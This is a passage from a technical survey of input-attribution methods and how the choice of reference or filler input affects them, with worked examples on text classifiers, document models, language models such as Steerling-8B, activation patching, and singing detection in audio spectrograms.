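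Integrated gradients scores far below a search that picks words blindly, but this is weaker evidence against it than it looks. The search could use about 1,000 runs to optimise the same score that the table reports. It also removed words by hiding them from attention, whereas integrated gradients used mask tokens as its reference input, and that mismatch alone can lower a score.

### The best method changes with the filler

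Picard and colleagues show how this happens in a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. To compute their deletion score, they replace the inputs one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, and add up the outputs along the way. A low total is good because it means the output fell early.

In a linear model, replacing input $i$ with the filler $c_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - c_i)$, so the best possible ranking starts with the input for which this quantity is largest. The same quantity is the integrated-gradients attribution of input $i$ with $c$ as the reference input. Integrated gradients therefore gets the best possible score when its reference is the filler used in the score, whatever that filler is.

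Take $f = x_1 + 2x_2$ and the input $(4, 1)$, which gives an output of 6:

| Filler | Outputs if $x_1$ goes first | Outputs if $x_2$ goes first | Better ranking | Attributions with this filler as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2, then 0 (total 2) | 4, then 0 (total 4) | $x_1$ first | 4 and 2 |
| (3, 0) | 5, then 3 (total 8) | 4, then 3 (total 7) | $x_2$ first | 1 and 2 |

An explanation computed from $(0, 0)$ does better than the other explanation on the first test and worse on the second, although the model is the same and both explanations are exact.

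Picard and colleagues prove that with a zero filler, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give the best ranking. Their second case adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. On average this changes the output by $w_i/2$ regardless of the pixel's original value, so only the weights matter. They conclude that the best method is then the plain gradient, which equals the weights. The proof seems to contain a sign error. Adding a positive amount to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output, so changing the pixels with the largest weights first gives the highest total, not the lowest. Their conclusion would hold if the program subtracted the noise. Still, the best ranking depends on the pixel values with a zero filler but not with added noise, so they are right that the best method depends on the filler.

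They found the same instability in real networks. With more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 photographs, the ranking by deletion score changed markedly with the filler. The reverse test, insertion, starts from a picture made only of filler and restores the top-ranked pixels first. Its rankings were steadier for the main network they tested, but that was because about 80 per cent of the insertion score accumulated while the pictures were still out-of-distribution. The score therefore mostly rewarded methods that quickly got the network out of that state. Subtracting one score from the other, which an earlier group had proposed to cancel the filler's effect, didn't stabilise the ranking.

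These networks classify images, but the argument about linear models applies to any kind of data. Sufficiency also resembles the early stages of insertion, since a text with 5 per cent of its words left has most of its content missing. It may therefore be the less reliable of the two text scores for a classifier with ordinary training.

Madsen and colleagues partly control for this problem with random masking. They mask the top-ranked tokens in steps, recompute the explanation after each step, and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking the same number of random tokens. Both masked texts have equally many gaps, so any general harm from gaps affects both. In their tests, occlusion was mostly more faithful than gradient-based methods. This may be true, but their score, like occlusion, removes words by masking, which favours occlusion just as comprehensiveness favoured Sequential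 Integrated Gradients.

### Separate references for text, position and image

A model that reads scanned documents needs several references at once. LayoutLMv3 takes in the words on a page, their order, their coordinates and a picture of the page. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, a benchmark of explanation methods for such models, extend the experiment of Hase and colleagues to choose a reference for each kind of input:

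1. They list candidate fillers for each kind of input, such as padding, mask and zero embeddings for tokens, and a mean or a random image for the picture.
2. For every combination of candidates, they replace 10, 25, 40 or 80 per cent of the words and image patches at random and measure how well the model still performs, averaged over three random seeds.
3. To score one candidate, they average the performance over all the combinations that contain it.
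4. For each kind of input, they pick the candidate that lowers performance least.

For LayoutLMv3, this procedure favoured the mask token for text, the mean image for the picture and the zero embedding for position. The zero vector thus ranked first for position but below the mask token for text. Because the procedure scores each filler by its average over many combinations with other fillers, the three it selects may not together disturb the model least. The measurements from the second step would show which combination does.

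Saifullah and colleagues then used the selected references both to compute explanations and to score them. Among 13 methods, tested on four models and eight datasets, they found occlusion the most faithful and interpretable overall. Using the same references for scoring probably helped occlusion. One of their 17 measures replaces one word or patch at a time with the reference and checks how well the fall in output correlates with the attributions. Feature ablation, a close relative of occlusion, computes its attributions by the same replacement, so it should score almost perfectly whatever the reference is. Feature ablation and occlusion clearly led on that measure. But raw attention weights, which use no reference, also ranked near the top for faithfulness, so the overlap between computing and scoring explanations can't explain the whole ranking.

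### A filler that leaks would also score well

The rule of picking the filler that causes the smallest fall in performance depends on Saifullah and colleagues' explicit assumption that all the candidates "inherently remove information". If they all remove the same amount, any extra fall must come from unfamiliar inputs, but if the amounts differ, the rule can pick the wrong filler.

Write $I$ for the fall in accuracy that a complete removal should cause, $U$ for the extra fall from unfamiliarity, and $K$ for the accuracy that the model keeps because the filler gives away part of what it replaced. The measured fall is

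$$D = I + U - K .$$

Suppose $I$ is 10 points. If a filler leaks nothing and its unfamiliarity adds 3 points to the fall, the total fall is 13. If a second filler leaks 6 points and its unfamiliarity adds 5, the total fall is 9, so the rule selects the second filler, although it is worse on both counts. A filler that put every original word back would have a fall of zero and rank first.

A filler can leak the information it is meant to replace. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills the gaps in the photograph, it replaces the snow with more snow, and if asked to remove the dog, it paints snow there too. Averaging over substitutes carries the same risk for text. If "good" is removed from "I loved every minute, the movie was good!", a language model would fill the gap with "great" or "wonderful", and the classifier's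 output would hardly change. Among the fillers that Picard and colleagues measured on images, those that kept the pictures more familiar also removed less information, so choosing a filler by performance alone could easily favour incomplete removal.

The candidates for text in *DocXEval* avoid this problem. They are a mask token, a padding token and a zero vector, which stay the same whatever word they replace and so can't reveal it. The rest of the page may reveal the word, and the page image may even show it, but that helps all three equally. For fixed fillers like these, $K$ is zero and the rule compares only unfamiliarity, as intended. The rule becomes unsafe once the list includes fillers that depend on the surrounding text or image.

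A fixed filler can still score well by biasing the model towards the most common label. In the collection where 91 per cent of the comments are harmless, a filler that made the classifier predict "not toxic" every time would keep accuracy at 91 per cent, however many words it replaced. Running the classifier on a text made only of that filler would reveal the bias, because the predicted probability of "toxic" would be close to zero instead of 0.09.

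## Text generators: a trained mask token or a second prompt

Training on texts with gaps can give a classifier a usable reference input. Most text generators lack this training because they learn by predicting the next token of unbroken text. One solution is to train a different kind of generator, as the developer Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B. The more common solution is to compare the prompt with a second prompt that differs in one relevant word, rather than with an input that represents absence.

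### Why next-token models lack a reference

For a text with tokens $x_1$ to $x_N$, next-token training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) .$$

The model always predicts from an unbroken run of real tokens. No term in the sum involves a text with its fifth word missing, so the model isn't trained to treat any token as a sign of a missing word. Training usually leaves padding tokens out of the loss and hides them from the other tokens, and an all-zero embedding never occurs. Enguehard's objection to BERT's untrained padding embedding applies here too, and these models have no mask token to use instead. The poor attributions that *Jacobian Scopes* got from zeros are therefore to be expected.

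Short contexts are an exception because the model was trained on the beginnings of documents, where it had to predict tokens from very little text. Deleting the opening paragraph of a prompt can therefore leave an ordinary, shorter prompt, while blanking out a word in the middle of a sentence leaves a kind of input the model was not trained on.

### One token or a whole answer

A sentiment classifier gives one output to explain, but a generator gives a score to every token in its vocabulary at every step. The usual choice is the logit or the log-probability of the token that the model actually generated. For an answer with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$ and a prompt $x$, the log-probabilities add up:

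$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) .$$

Integrated gradients is linear in the output, so the attributions for the whole answer are the sums of those for its tokens.

When the program removes the prompt, it keeps the earlier tokens of the answer, which can make the later ones easy to predict. Suppose a prompt about the Eiffel Tower produces the answer "Paris, France". The prompt might raise the log-probability of "Paris" from −6 to −0.1, but that of "France" only from −0.4 to −0.1, because "Paris" already makes "France" likely. "France" then looks almost independent of the prompt, although the prompt led to it through "Paris". A program that also attributes each token to earlier answer tokens would show this link.

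### Steerling-8B: masking as part of the training

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. All the results come from Guide Labs, which built the model, chose the criteria and ran the tests.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It is trained to predict the original tokens after random ones are replaced with a mask token. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 mask tokens, fills in the one it can predict with the highest confidence, and repeats this until the block is complete. The mask token is therefore a normal input to the model.

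Guide Labs defines the attribution of token $i$ as

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}) ,$$

where $\ell_y$ is the logit of the output token $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with token $i$ replaced by a reference that stands for absence. With the mask token as that reference, this is occlusion.

The paper sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The first, agreement, concerns how well the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input. If $\Delta \ell_y$ is the change that occurs and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ the change implied by the scores, agreement requires

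$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

for some tolerance $\xi$. If "Eiffel" has a score of 3.0 and masking it lowers the logit of "Paris" by 2.8, the error is 0.2. The second condition, validity, is that the model's training must have included the kind of altered input used in the explanation.

An explanation can meet one of the two conditions, agreement and validity, and fail the other. Occlusion with zeros in an ordinary generator has perfect agreement, because each score is the measured effect of inserting zeros, but it isn't valid. In a model trained with masks, masking a word is valid, but a plain gradient may still predict the effect poorly.

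### How familiar the masked inputs are

For Steerling-8B, the case for validity is strong as far as masked tokens go. In the later stages of training, Guide Labs drew the masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1. The probability that exactly $k$ of $N$ tokens are masked is then

$$\int_0^1 \binom{N}{k} t^k (1-t)^{N-k}\, dt = \frac{1}{N+1} ,$$

which doesn't depend on $k$. In a block of 64 tokens, a single gap and a completely empty block are equally common, at one in 65 each. At a fixed rate of 15 per cent, as in BERT's original training, a fully masked block would practically never occur.

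In the final stage, which trained the model to follow instructions, Guide Labs masked tokens in both the user's messages and the answers, although only the answers counted towards the loss. It masked the messages to keep prompts with gaps in the training data. But a fully masked prompt beside an intact answer was very rare at this stage, because one masking rate applied to the whole conversation. That combination matters when the program explains a token late in an answer by masking the entire prompt at once.

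Masking can also reduce a model's accuracy. During the main stage of training, the typical masking rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell in the second half. Guide Labs blames the heavy masking, and a short comparison run supports this, with MMLU accuracy of 41.6 per cent at uniform rates and 28.0 per cent at rates around 80 per cent.

### The points between the mask and the word

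Guide Labs computes the attributions with integrated gradients rather than by masking, and uses the mask embedding as the reference. The model was trained only on the two ends of the line from mask to word, though Guide Labs describes the whole line as "a path of states the model was trained on". Halfway along it, a position holds half of the mask embedding plus half of the embedding of "Eiffel", which never happens in training.

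With two tokens, the model has trained on four states, which can be pictured as the corners of a square: both tokens visible, either one masked, or both masked. Fading both tokens in together follows the diagonal, which touches only two corners, while fading in one token follows an edge between two corners. With $N$ tokens, the diagonal still touches only two of the $2^N$ corners.

The paper applies a stricter standard to its steering method, which adds a topic's direction to the model's internal numbers to push the text towards that topic. After the main stage of training, steering failed at any strength for about a third of topics. The paper's explanation is that such additions were out-of-distribution because they had not occurred in training. By the same reasoning, half-masked embeddings are out-of-distribution too.

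The half-masked points may be harmless in practice. In Enguehard's tests on BERT, the straight line from the mask token did well despite passing through such points. The same may not hold for Steerling-8B. Plotting its logit along the line, as Prakash and colleagues did for DNA, would show whether the output behaves erratically between the endpoints.

The program can follow a path made entirely of trained states by starting from a fully masked prompt and restoring one token at a time. Suppose the logit of "Paris" is 1 with both "Eiffel" and "Tower" masked, 6 with only "Eiffel" visible, 2 with only "Tower" visible, and 6.5 with both visible.

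| Order of restoring | Credit for "Eiffel" | Credit for "Tower" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eiffel" first | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| "Tower" first | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Average | 4.75 | 0.75 | 5.5 |

The averages are Shapley values with the mask token as the reference. They satisfy completeness, and computing them doesn't require blended embeddings. However, a 20-token prompt has over a million combinations of masked and visible tokens, which is too many to run, so a program would have to sample them.

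### What the scores would have to predict

Guide Labs' formula for the score of token $i$ moves that token's embedding from the mask to the word, but it doesn't specify what happens to the other tokens. If they stay fixed, the masking identity from the sentiment classifiers applies, and the score equals $\alpha_i$ apart from numerical error. One extra run with the token masked would then give $\alpha_i$ exactly, without using any untrained points.

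If all the tokens fade in together, the scores divide up the total change, and a token's share may not match the effect of masking it alone. In the earlier multiplication example, each number's score was only half the effect of setting it to zero, so the error was as large as the score. Masking one token at a time would be safer under both of Guide Labs' conditions, although those scores won't necessarily predict the effect of masking several tokens at once.

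The paper's four measures of interpretability all concern its concept module, a layer that splits each prediction into contributions from topics. For input attribution, the paper shows only one example, a prompt shaded by attribution score. It doesn't report the error $\xi$ for input tokens or include a test with planted cues like the one Bastings and colleagues ran. The paper makes a good argument for using the mask token as a reference, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the resulting attributions.

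Few developers could adopt this reference for a model they already have. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, ranged from 48.2 to 67.3 per cent. That comparison can't separate any loss in performance from masking from the effect of training with less computing.

### A second prompt as the reference

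*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses pairs of prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". A good language model continues the first with "are" and the second with "is". Both prompts are ordinary English, so the reference needs no filler.

Let the output to explain be $M$, the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". Suppose $M$ is 0.5 for the prompt with "keys" and −0.5 for the prompt with "key". Integrated gradients with the second prompt as the reference assigns exactly zero to "The", "on", "the" and "cabinet", because their embeddings are the same in both prompts. By completeness, "keys" gets the whole difference of 1.0.

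Two ordinary runs of the model would show everything in this attribution. The researcher determined which word would get the credit by choosing which word to change. Comparing the influence of several words requires several pairs of prompts, such as one that changes "cabinet" to "cabinets" to check whether the nearer noun also affects the verb.

Researchers therefore use second prompts mainly to find out which components inside the model carry the difference. In activation patching, they run the model on both prompts and record the output of each component. They then run it on the second prompt again, but with one component's output copied from the first run. Suppose the component is an attention head, which moves information between tokens:

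| Run | Prompt | Component | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | "The keys on the cabinet" | unchanged | 0.5 |
| Second prompt | "The key on the cabinet" | unchanged | −0.5 |
| Patched | "The key on the cabinet" | head's output from the first run | 0.3 |

Copying this one output moves $M$ from −0.5 to 0.3, which is 80 per cent of the way to 0.5. The head apparently carries much of the information that the subject is plural. The patched run is still artificial, since one head's output comes from "keys" while the rest of the model receives "key", but every number in the copied output was computed from a real sentence.

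### Estimating all the patches at once

A patched run is needed for each component or connection. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards, has 32,491 connections between its components. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from gradients. For the connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L ,$$

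where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the first and second prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss (here $-M$) with respect to the input of $v$. The program needs only two forward runs and one backward run for the whole network.

The estimate has the same weakness as any plain gradient: it misses a connection that matters if the output has levelled off at the first prompt. Hanna and colleagues therefore combine it with integrated gradients. Write $z$ and $z'$ for the token embeddings of the two prompts. Their method replaces the single gradient with an average over $m$ blends:

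$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right) .$$

They found that five blends were enough. The blends lie between the embeddings of "key" and "keys" and don't correspond to any word, so the path still passes through inputs that aren't real text, even though both ends are real sentences. Shuffled DNA had the same problem.

They tested the methods on six simple tasks for GPT-2 small. For each task, they kept a small set of high-scoring connections, called a circuit, and gave the other connections their values from the second prompt. A circuit scores 1 if the model still performs as it does on the first prompt and 0 if it performs as it does on the second. On subject–verb agreement, plain attribution patching found only useless circuits below 1,000 connections. The version with blends avoided this failure, and its circuits were at least as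 good as those from plain attribution patching on all six tasks.

On a task about who receives an object, however, both gradient methods levelled off at a score of about 0.6 when they explained a difference in logits, while circuits found by actual patching scored above 0.8. The test also fills the removed connections with values from the same second prompts that the methods use as their reference. A good score therefore shows that a circuit explains that contrast, and a different contrast could favour a different circuit.

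A reference can also change without notice when a formula omits a term. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) both write plain attribution patching as a connection's activation times its gradient, without subtracting the second prompt's activation, which makes the reference zero. If the activation is 5 for the first prompt and 4.8 for the second, and the gradient is 2, moving to the second prompt changes the loss by an estimated −0.4, while moving to zero changes it by an estimated −10. With the zero reference, a component that hardly distinguishes the prompts would look decisive. For their main method, both papers use a second prompt together with integrated gradients.

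### Noise or another word

Adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words is an automatic alternative to writing a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with word substitution in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

They first used 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", with GPT-2 XL. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. They then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time to find where the model recalls the fact. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which would suggest that recall happens there, but the peak almost vanished with substitution. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with substitution. However, substitution gave the sharper result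 for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, another language model.

Their second test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". In one version they substituted "Mary" for the second "John", which makes "John" the right answer. In the other they added noise to the embedding of the second "John". The important heads differed between the two references. Noise even gave a negative score to a head that earlier work had found to help with the task.

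The model's attention patterns suggest why. Some heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the answer. On the original sentences, an average of 0.58 of their attention went to the correct name. After substitution, the pattern was the same but with the two names exchanged. After noise, their attention was split between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda also restored the heads that steer these copying heads away from the wrong name. This recovered the whole difference between the two names' logits after substitution (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only 0.49 of it after noise.

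It seems that noise removed the information and also disrupted the mechanism that uses it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they tested no model above 6 billion parameters. They recommend substituting another word where a suitable one exists, and using noise only where none does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) adds that the model can still give the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than usual, and that researchers had made little use of noise recently.

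### What a contrast leaves out

Comparing a prompt with a second prompt can't show the effect of anything the two share. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this by replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden. Patching can find the components that distinguish the two, but it misses those that detect a political leader or represent that the answer is a country, because these work the same way for both. Similarly, comparing "keys" with "key" can't show why the model predicts a verb.

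The result also depends on which word is changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they missed most of the heads that copy names. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three of these heads. They recommend trying several words.

The output being explained can also be a contrast. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains the log-probability of the correct answer, so a head that raises the logits of all names counts as important in the example with John and Mary. If the output is instead the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", that head's effect cancels. Zhang and Nanda prefer the difference for this reason. A developer who wants to know why the model answered with a name at all would need to include that head in the explanation.

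The method is easiest to use with short, regular prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that three common versions of attribution patching require a second prompt aligned with the first. "Tirana, the capital of" can be paired with "Brasilia, the capital of", provided that both names take up the same number of tokens, but a request to summarise a ten-page contract has no obvious partner.

### Current tools and tests

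Older defaults are still in use for scoring the input tokens themselves. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes earlier implementations of integrated gradients as using zero or padding embeddings, and cites Captum, a widely used software library for attribution. These implementations run on a next-token model without an error, even though the model was never trained to treat either embedding as missing input.

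Newer tests on larger models mostly rank internal components. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares several methods on Llama and Qwen, two families of open language models. Its scores are higher when the top-ranked components preserve more of the model's performance. The table gives four of its tasks, with attention heads and other large components as the units:

| Method | Subject–verb agreement, with a noun in between | Addition | Weekdays | Hours |
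|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Expected gradients | 1.26 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times input | 1.21 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Gradient times input does almost as well on verbs but fails on all three arithmetic tasks. It doesn't integrate along a path, and it implicitly uses zero as its reference, so either could explain the failure. Expected gradients, which averages over many references, does about as well as integrated gradients except on the task about hours, where it does worse, so averaging brought no clear benefit on these tasks. The ranking applies to components inside the model, and a method that finds the right attention heads could still give wrong scores to the words of a prompt.

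## Singing detection: what to put in a gap in a spectrogram

Silence is a natural way to represent absent sound. Filling a gap with zeros produces silence in a waveform, but many audio models take a standardised log-mel spectrogram as input, where zero represents an average sound level. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, compared five fillers for gaps in such a spectrogram and found that the explanations changed with the filler.

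### Three meanings of zero

The network being explained takes in 1.6 seconds of music and outputs the probability that someone is singing at the midpoint. Mishra's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Machine Listening* (2020), describes the input as a log-mel spectrogram with 80 pitch bands and 115 time slices, one every 14 milliseconds. Before taking the logarithm, the software raises any value below $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-7}$. It then standardises each band using that band's average and spread over the training songs.

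For a strength $x$ in a band with average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the network receives

$$s = \frac{\ln(\max(x, 10^{-7})) - \mu}{\sigma} .$$

Suppose a band has an average of −4 and a spread of 3. The natural logarithm of $10^{-7}$ is −16.1, so silence becomes (−16.1 + 4)/3, or about −4.

| What fills the gap | Value after the logarithm | Value after standardisation | Level of sound |
|---|---|---|---|
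| Zeros in the waveform | −16.1 | −4.0 | Silence |
| Zeros in the log-mel spectrogram | 0 | 1.3 | About 55 times the band's typical strength |
| Zeros in the standardised spectrogram | −4 | 0 | Average for the band |

A program that fills gaps after standardisation must use −4.0 for silence in this band, and another number in any band with a different average or spread.

### Ten segments and five fillers

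Mishra and colleagues computed their explanations with SoundLIME, a version of LIME for sound. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple formula to a model's outputs on altered copies of one input. SoundLIME divides the excerpt into ten segments, which are either stretches of 0.16 seconds or groups of eight neighbouring bands. It makes thousands of copies with filler in a random selection of segments, runs the detector on each, and finds the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

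$$\sum_i \rho_i \Big( C_i - b - \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 .$$

Here $C_i$ is the detector's output for copy $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if that copy keeps segment $j$ and 0 if filler replaces it. The factor $\rho_i$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The weight $w_j$ is segment $j$'s attribution. If every segment has a 50% chance of being replaced, about half of a typical copy is filler, far more than when occlusion replaces one segment at a time.

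The five fillers were zero, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the average value in the excerpt, and random noise. Mishra and colleagues describe the first three as near silent and the other two as sound without the features that distinguish singing.

Because SoundLIME picks its copies at random, two runs on the same excerpt can disagree even with the same filler. To measure this, the researchers ran it five times on each of 400 excerpts from Jamendo, the song collection that also supplied the detector's training data. They took the top three segments from each run and counted how many different segments appeared across the five runs. A count of three means that every run picked the same segments. With zeros as filler, the median count fell to four only at 50,000 copies or more, so they used 70,000 to compare the fillers. At that number, the results were stable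 for every filler except the dataset minimum, which was unstable in three of four tests.

Ten segments allow only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different copies, so the number used is strange. Running each different copy once would have removed the randomness and taken about a seventieth as many runs.

They then explained eight excerpts using each of the five fillers. For one excerpt, with a 0.915 probability of singing, the top three segments were 1, 4 and 3 when the filler was zeros, but 5, 7 and 8 when it was the excerpt's average. In seven of the eight excerpts, no segment appeared in all five explanations. The table shows how many segments each pair of fillers had in common over the eight excerpts, out of a possible 24. If each explanation were a random pick of three segments from ten, this total would be about 7.

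| | Zero | Dataset minimum | Excerpt minimum | Excerpt average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset minimum | 7 | | | |
| Excerpt minimum | 6 | 15 | | |
| Excerpt average | 13 | 6 | 6 | |
| Noise | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

Explanations made with the two minima largely agree, and those made with zeros agree with those made with the excerpt's average. Most other pairs agree about as often as random picks would. These results come from only eight excerpts, but Mishra and colleagues also compared fillers on 1,800 excerpts, without the dataset minimum. Explanations made with the excerpt's average were again the closest to those made with zeros, while those made with noise often shared no segment with the zero-filled ones.

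### Where each filler went in

This pattern helps to show at which stage the program inserted the fillers. The 2020 study mentions standardising only the noise, and Mishra writes in the thesis that the program "does not perform any normalisation" on the copies filled with zeros. The zeros therefore seem to have gone straight into the standardised spectrogram, where zero represents average loudness. This would explain why they gave results similar to those from the excerpt's average and different from those from the minima.

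The noise results also suggest that the program inserted the zeros after standardisation. The noise had an average of 0 and a spread of 1 before standardisation, so in the example band it would end up with an average of 1.3 and a spread of only 0.3. Zeros inserted before standardisation would also have become 1.3, making the two fillers almost the same. Their explanations should then have agreed often, but they agreed less than any other pair.

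So zero doesn't belong in the near-silent group. Mishra and colleagues nearly reach this conclusion when they warn that a zero in a log-scaled spectrogram can make quiet parts louder. Despite its name, the noise would also be a loud and nearly constant sound if most bands resemble the example.

The dataset minimum may not correspond to any possible sound. Suppose another band has an average of −2 and a spread of 2, so silence there is about −7 after standardisation. If −7 is the lowest value in the dataset and the program writes it into every band, the first band receives the equivalent of −25 before standardisation, which no recording can produce because the floor is −16.1. The studies don't specify whether the program computed the minimum before or after standardisation, so this is only a possible reason for the unstable explanations.

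Inserting the filler earlier in the processing avoids these problems. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) replaces 100-millisecond stretches of the waveform with zeros, which mean silence in a waveform, or with noise of varying strength. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) fills gaps in the spectrogram before combining the frequencies into bands and taking the logarithm, then completes each model's preprocessing. One of its fillers is each frequency's average strength over the clip.

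Even an average filler depends on whether it is computed before or after taking the logarithm. Strengths of 0.001 and 1 average about 0.5, whose natural logarithm is −0.7. Averaging their logarithms instead gives −3.5, a much quieter filler.

### Choosing a filler from labels

Mishra and colleagues propose choosing the filler whose explanations best match known labels. If the labels show that someone sings in segments 2 and 4, and the detector correctly reports singing, a good filler should make those two segments score highest.

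Most 1.6-second excerpts contain singing throughout or not at all, so they made their own excerpts from 50 songs with separate vocal and instrumental tracks. In each instrumental excerpt, they replaced three of the ten segments with the vocal track from the same moments. This gave 2,000 excerpts, of which they kept the 656 that the detector classified as singing.

| Filler | All three segments match, per cent | At least two match, per cent |
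|---|---|---|
| Excerpt average | about 34 | 83.7 |
| Zero | 23.9 | 80.8 |
| Noise | 18.4 | 80.0 |
| Excerpt minimum | 7.2 | 62.7 |
| Random pick | 0.8 | 18.3 |

The last row is the chance of a match when picking three segments at random. All four fillers did far better than chance, and the excerpt's average did best. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the detector is more sensitive to the other three fillers, so inserting them is less like removing a segment.

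The average may have worked best because it keeps the gap about as loud as the rest of the excerpt. In a quiet excerpt with an average of −1 after standardisation, zeros make the gap louder than the music. The excerpt's minimum makes a sharp-edged hole in all 80 bands at once, which is rare in ordinary songs. This reasoning applies to gaps in time. Explanations by pitch can't be tested the same way, because the labels show when someone sings but not which bands the voice occupies.

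The main weakness of the procedure is that it judges fillers by labels of where the singing is, while an attribution should show what the detector used. Suppose a detector had learned to respond to the drum fill that often comes before a verse. A filler that exposed this would produce attributions that disagree with the labels, so the procedure would reject it in favour of one that happened to highlight the voice. Developers therefore can't use a filler chosen this way to check whether a detector relies on singing.

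The detector's task makes the labels an even less certain standard, because a correct explanation can differ from them. The detector learned to detect singing at the midpoint of the excerpt, on the border between the fifth and sixth segments. When three segments are chosen at random, there is a 47 per cent chance that neither of these two contains singing, so "no singing" is the right answer. Even when one of them does, it may be right for the detector to give little weight to singing near the ends of the excerpt.

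Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the excerpts were also out-of-distribution, because the detector was trained on voices with accompaniment and these segments contain voices alone. The average isn't always clearly better. In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) tried zero, the minimum and the average on a comparable singing detector and got similar results from all three. They divided the spectrogram into 20 blocks instead of ten segments, which may explain some of the difference.

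### Removing an instrument instead of a block

A block of a spectrogram is a poor unit for music because sounds overlap. A guitar and a voice can share the same block, and a single note can spread over bands that are far apart. Replacing a block therefore removes parts of several sounds without removing any of them completely.

*audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) removes whole instruments instead. It uses source-separation software to split a recording into estimated tracks, such as vocals, drums, bass and piano. It then makes altered copies by mixing some of the tracks and leaving out the rest, and fits a linear formula as LIME does. Silence works as a filler here because it replaces a track before mixing, so the copy is still music, made up of the remaining tracks.

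The audioLIME paper tests the method on two models that label songs with tags such as "rock" or "electronic". One model takes spectrograms as input and the other takes waveforms. For 100 songs, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring components and checked whether the top tag stayed the same. It stayed the same more often with audioLIME than with SoundLIME or a random selection of components. The test itself favours audioLIME, because a few separated instruments still sound like music, while a spectrogram reduced to a few blocks is mostly gaps.

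An experiment with a planted cue provides stronger evidence. In *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) trained networks to tell guitar from piano on clips in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. Accuracy was 99.9 per cent on new clips of the same kind but 12.6 per cent when drums accompanied the piano instead, so the networks had mainly learned to detect drums. When the networks mistook piano for guitar on the reversed clips, audioLIME ranked drums first in more than 99 per cent of cases. This held with two kinds of separation software and with the true instrument tracks, so errors in separation hardly mattered. On untrained networks, the top instrument varied at random, as it should.

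Four to six tracks give only 16 to 64 possible mixes. The program ran them all, so the explanations had none of the instability that affected SoundLIME.

The planted cue was an easy case, because it exactly matched one of the tracks the program could remove. The method can't show which aspect of an instrument mattered, such as its rhythm or its tone. Haunschmid and colleagues also note that separation software handles only a few types of sound and can introduce artefacts.

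Removing an instrument doesn't always remove information, either. In the training clips, drums indicated guitar and their absence indicated piano equally well, so a mix without drums was evidence for "piano" rather than a neutral starting point. The attribution correctly shows that adding drums pushed the networks towards "guitar". But when the networks answer "piano" for a guitar clip without drums, the method can't attribute that answer to the missing drums, because there are none to remove.

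### A test with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give a wrong answer. Whoever makes the change knows exactly what caused the error, so Praher and colleagues used such examples to test explanations of a singing detector. They tested LIME on spectrogram blocks and filled the removed blocks with the average, so their results don't directly apply to removal by source separation.

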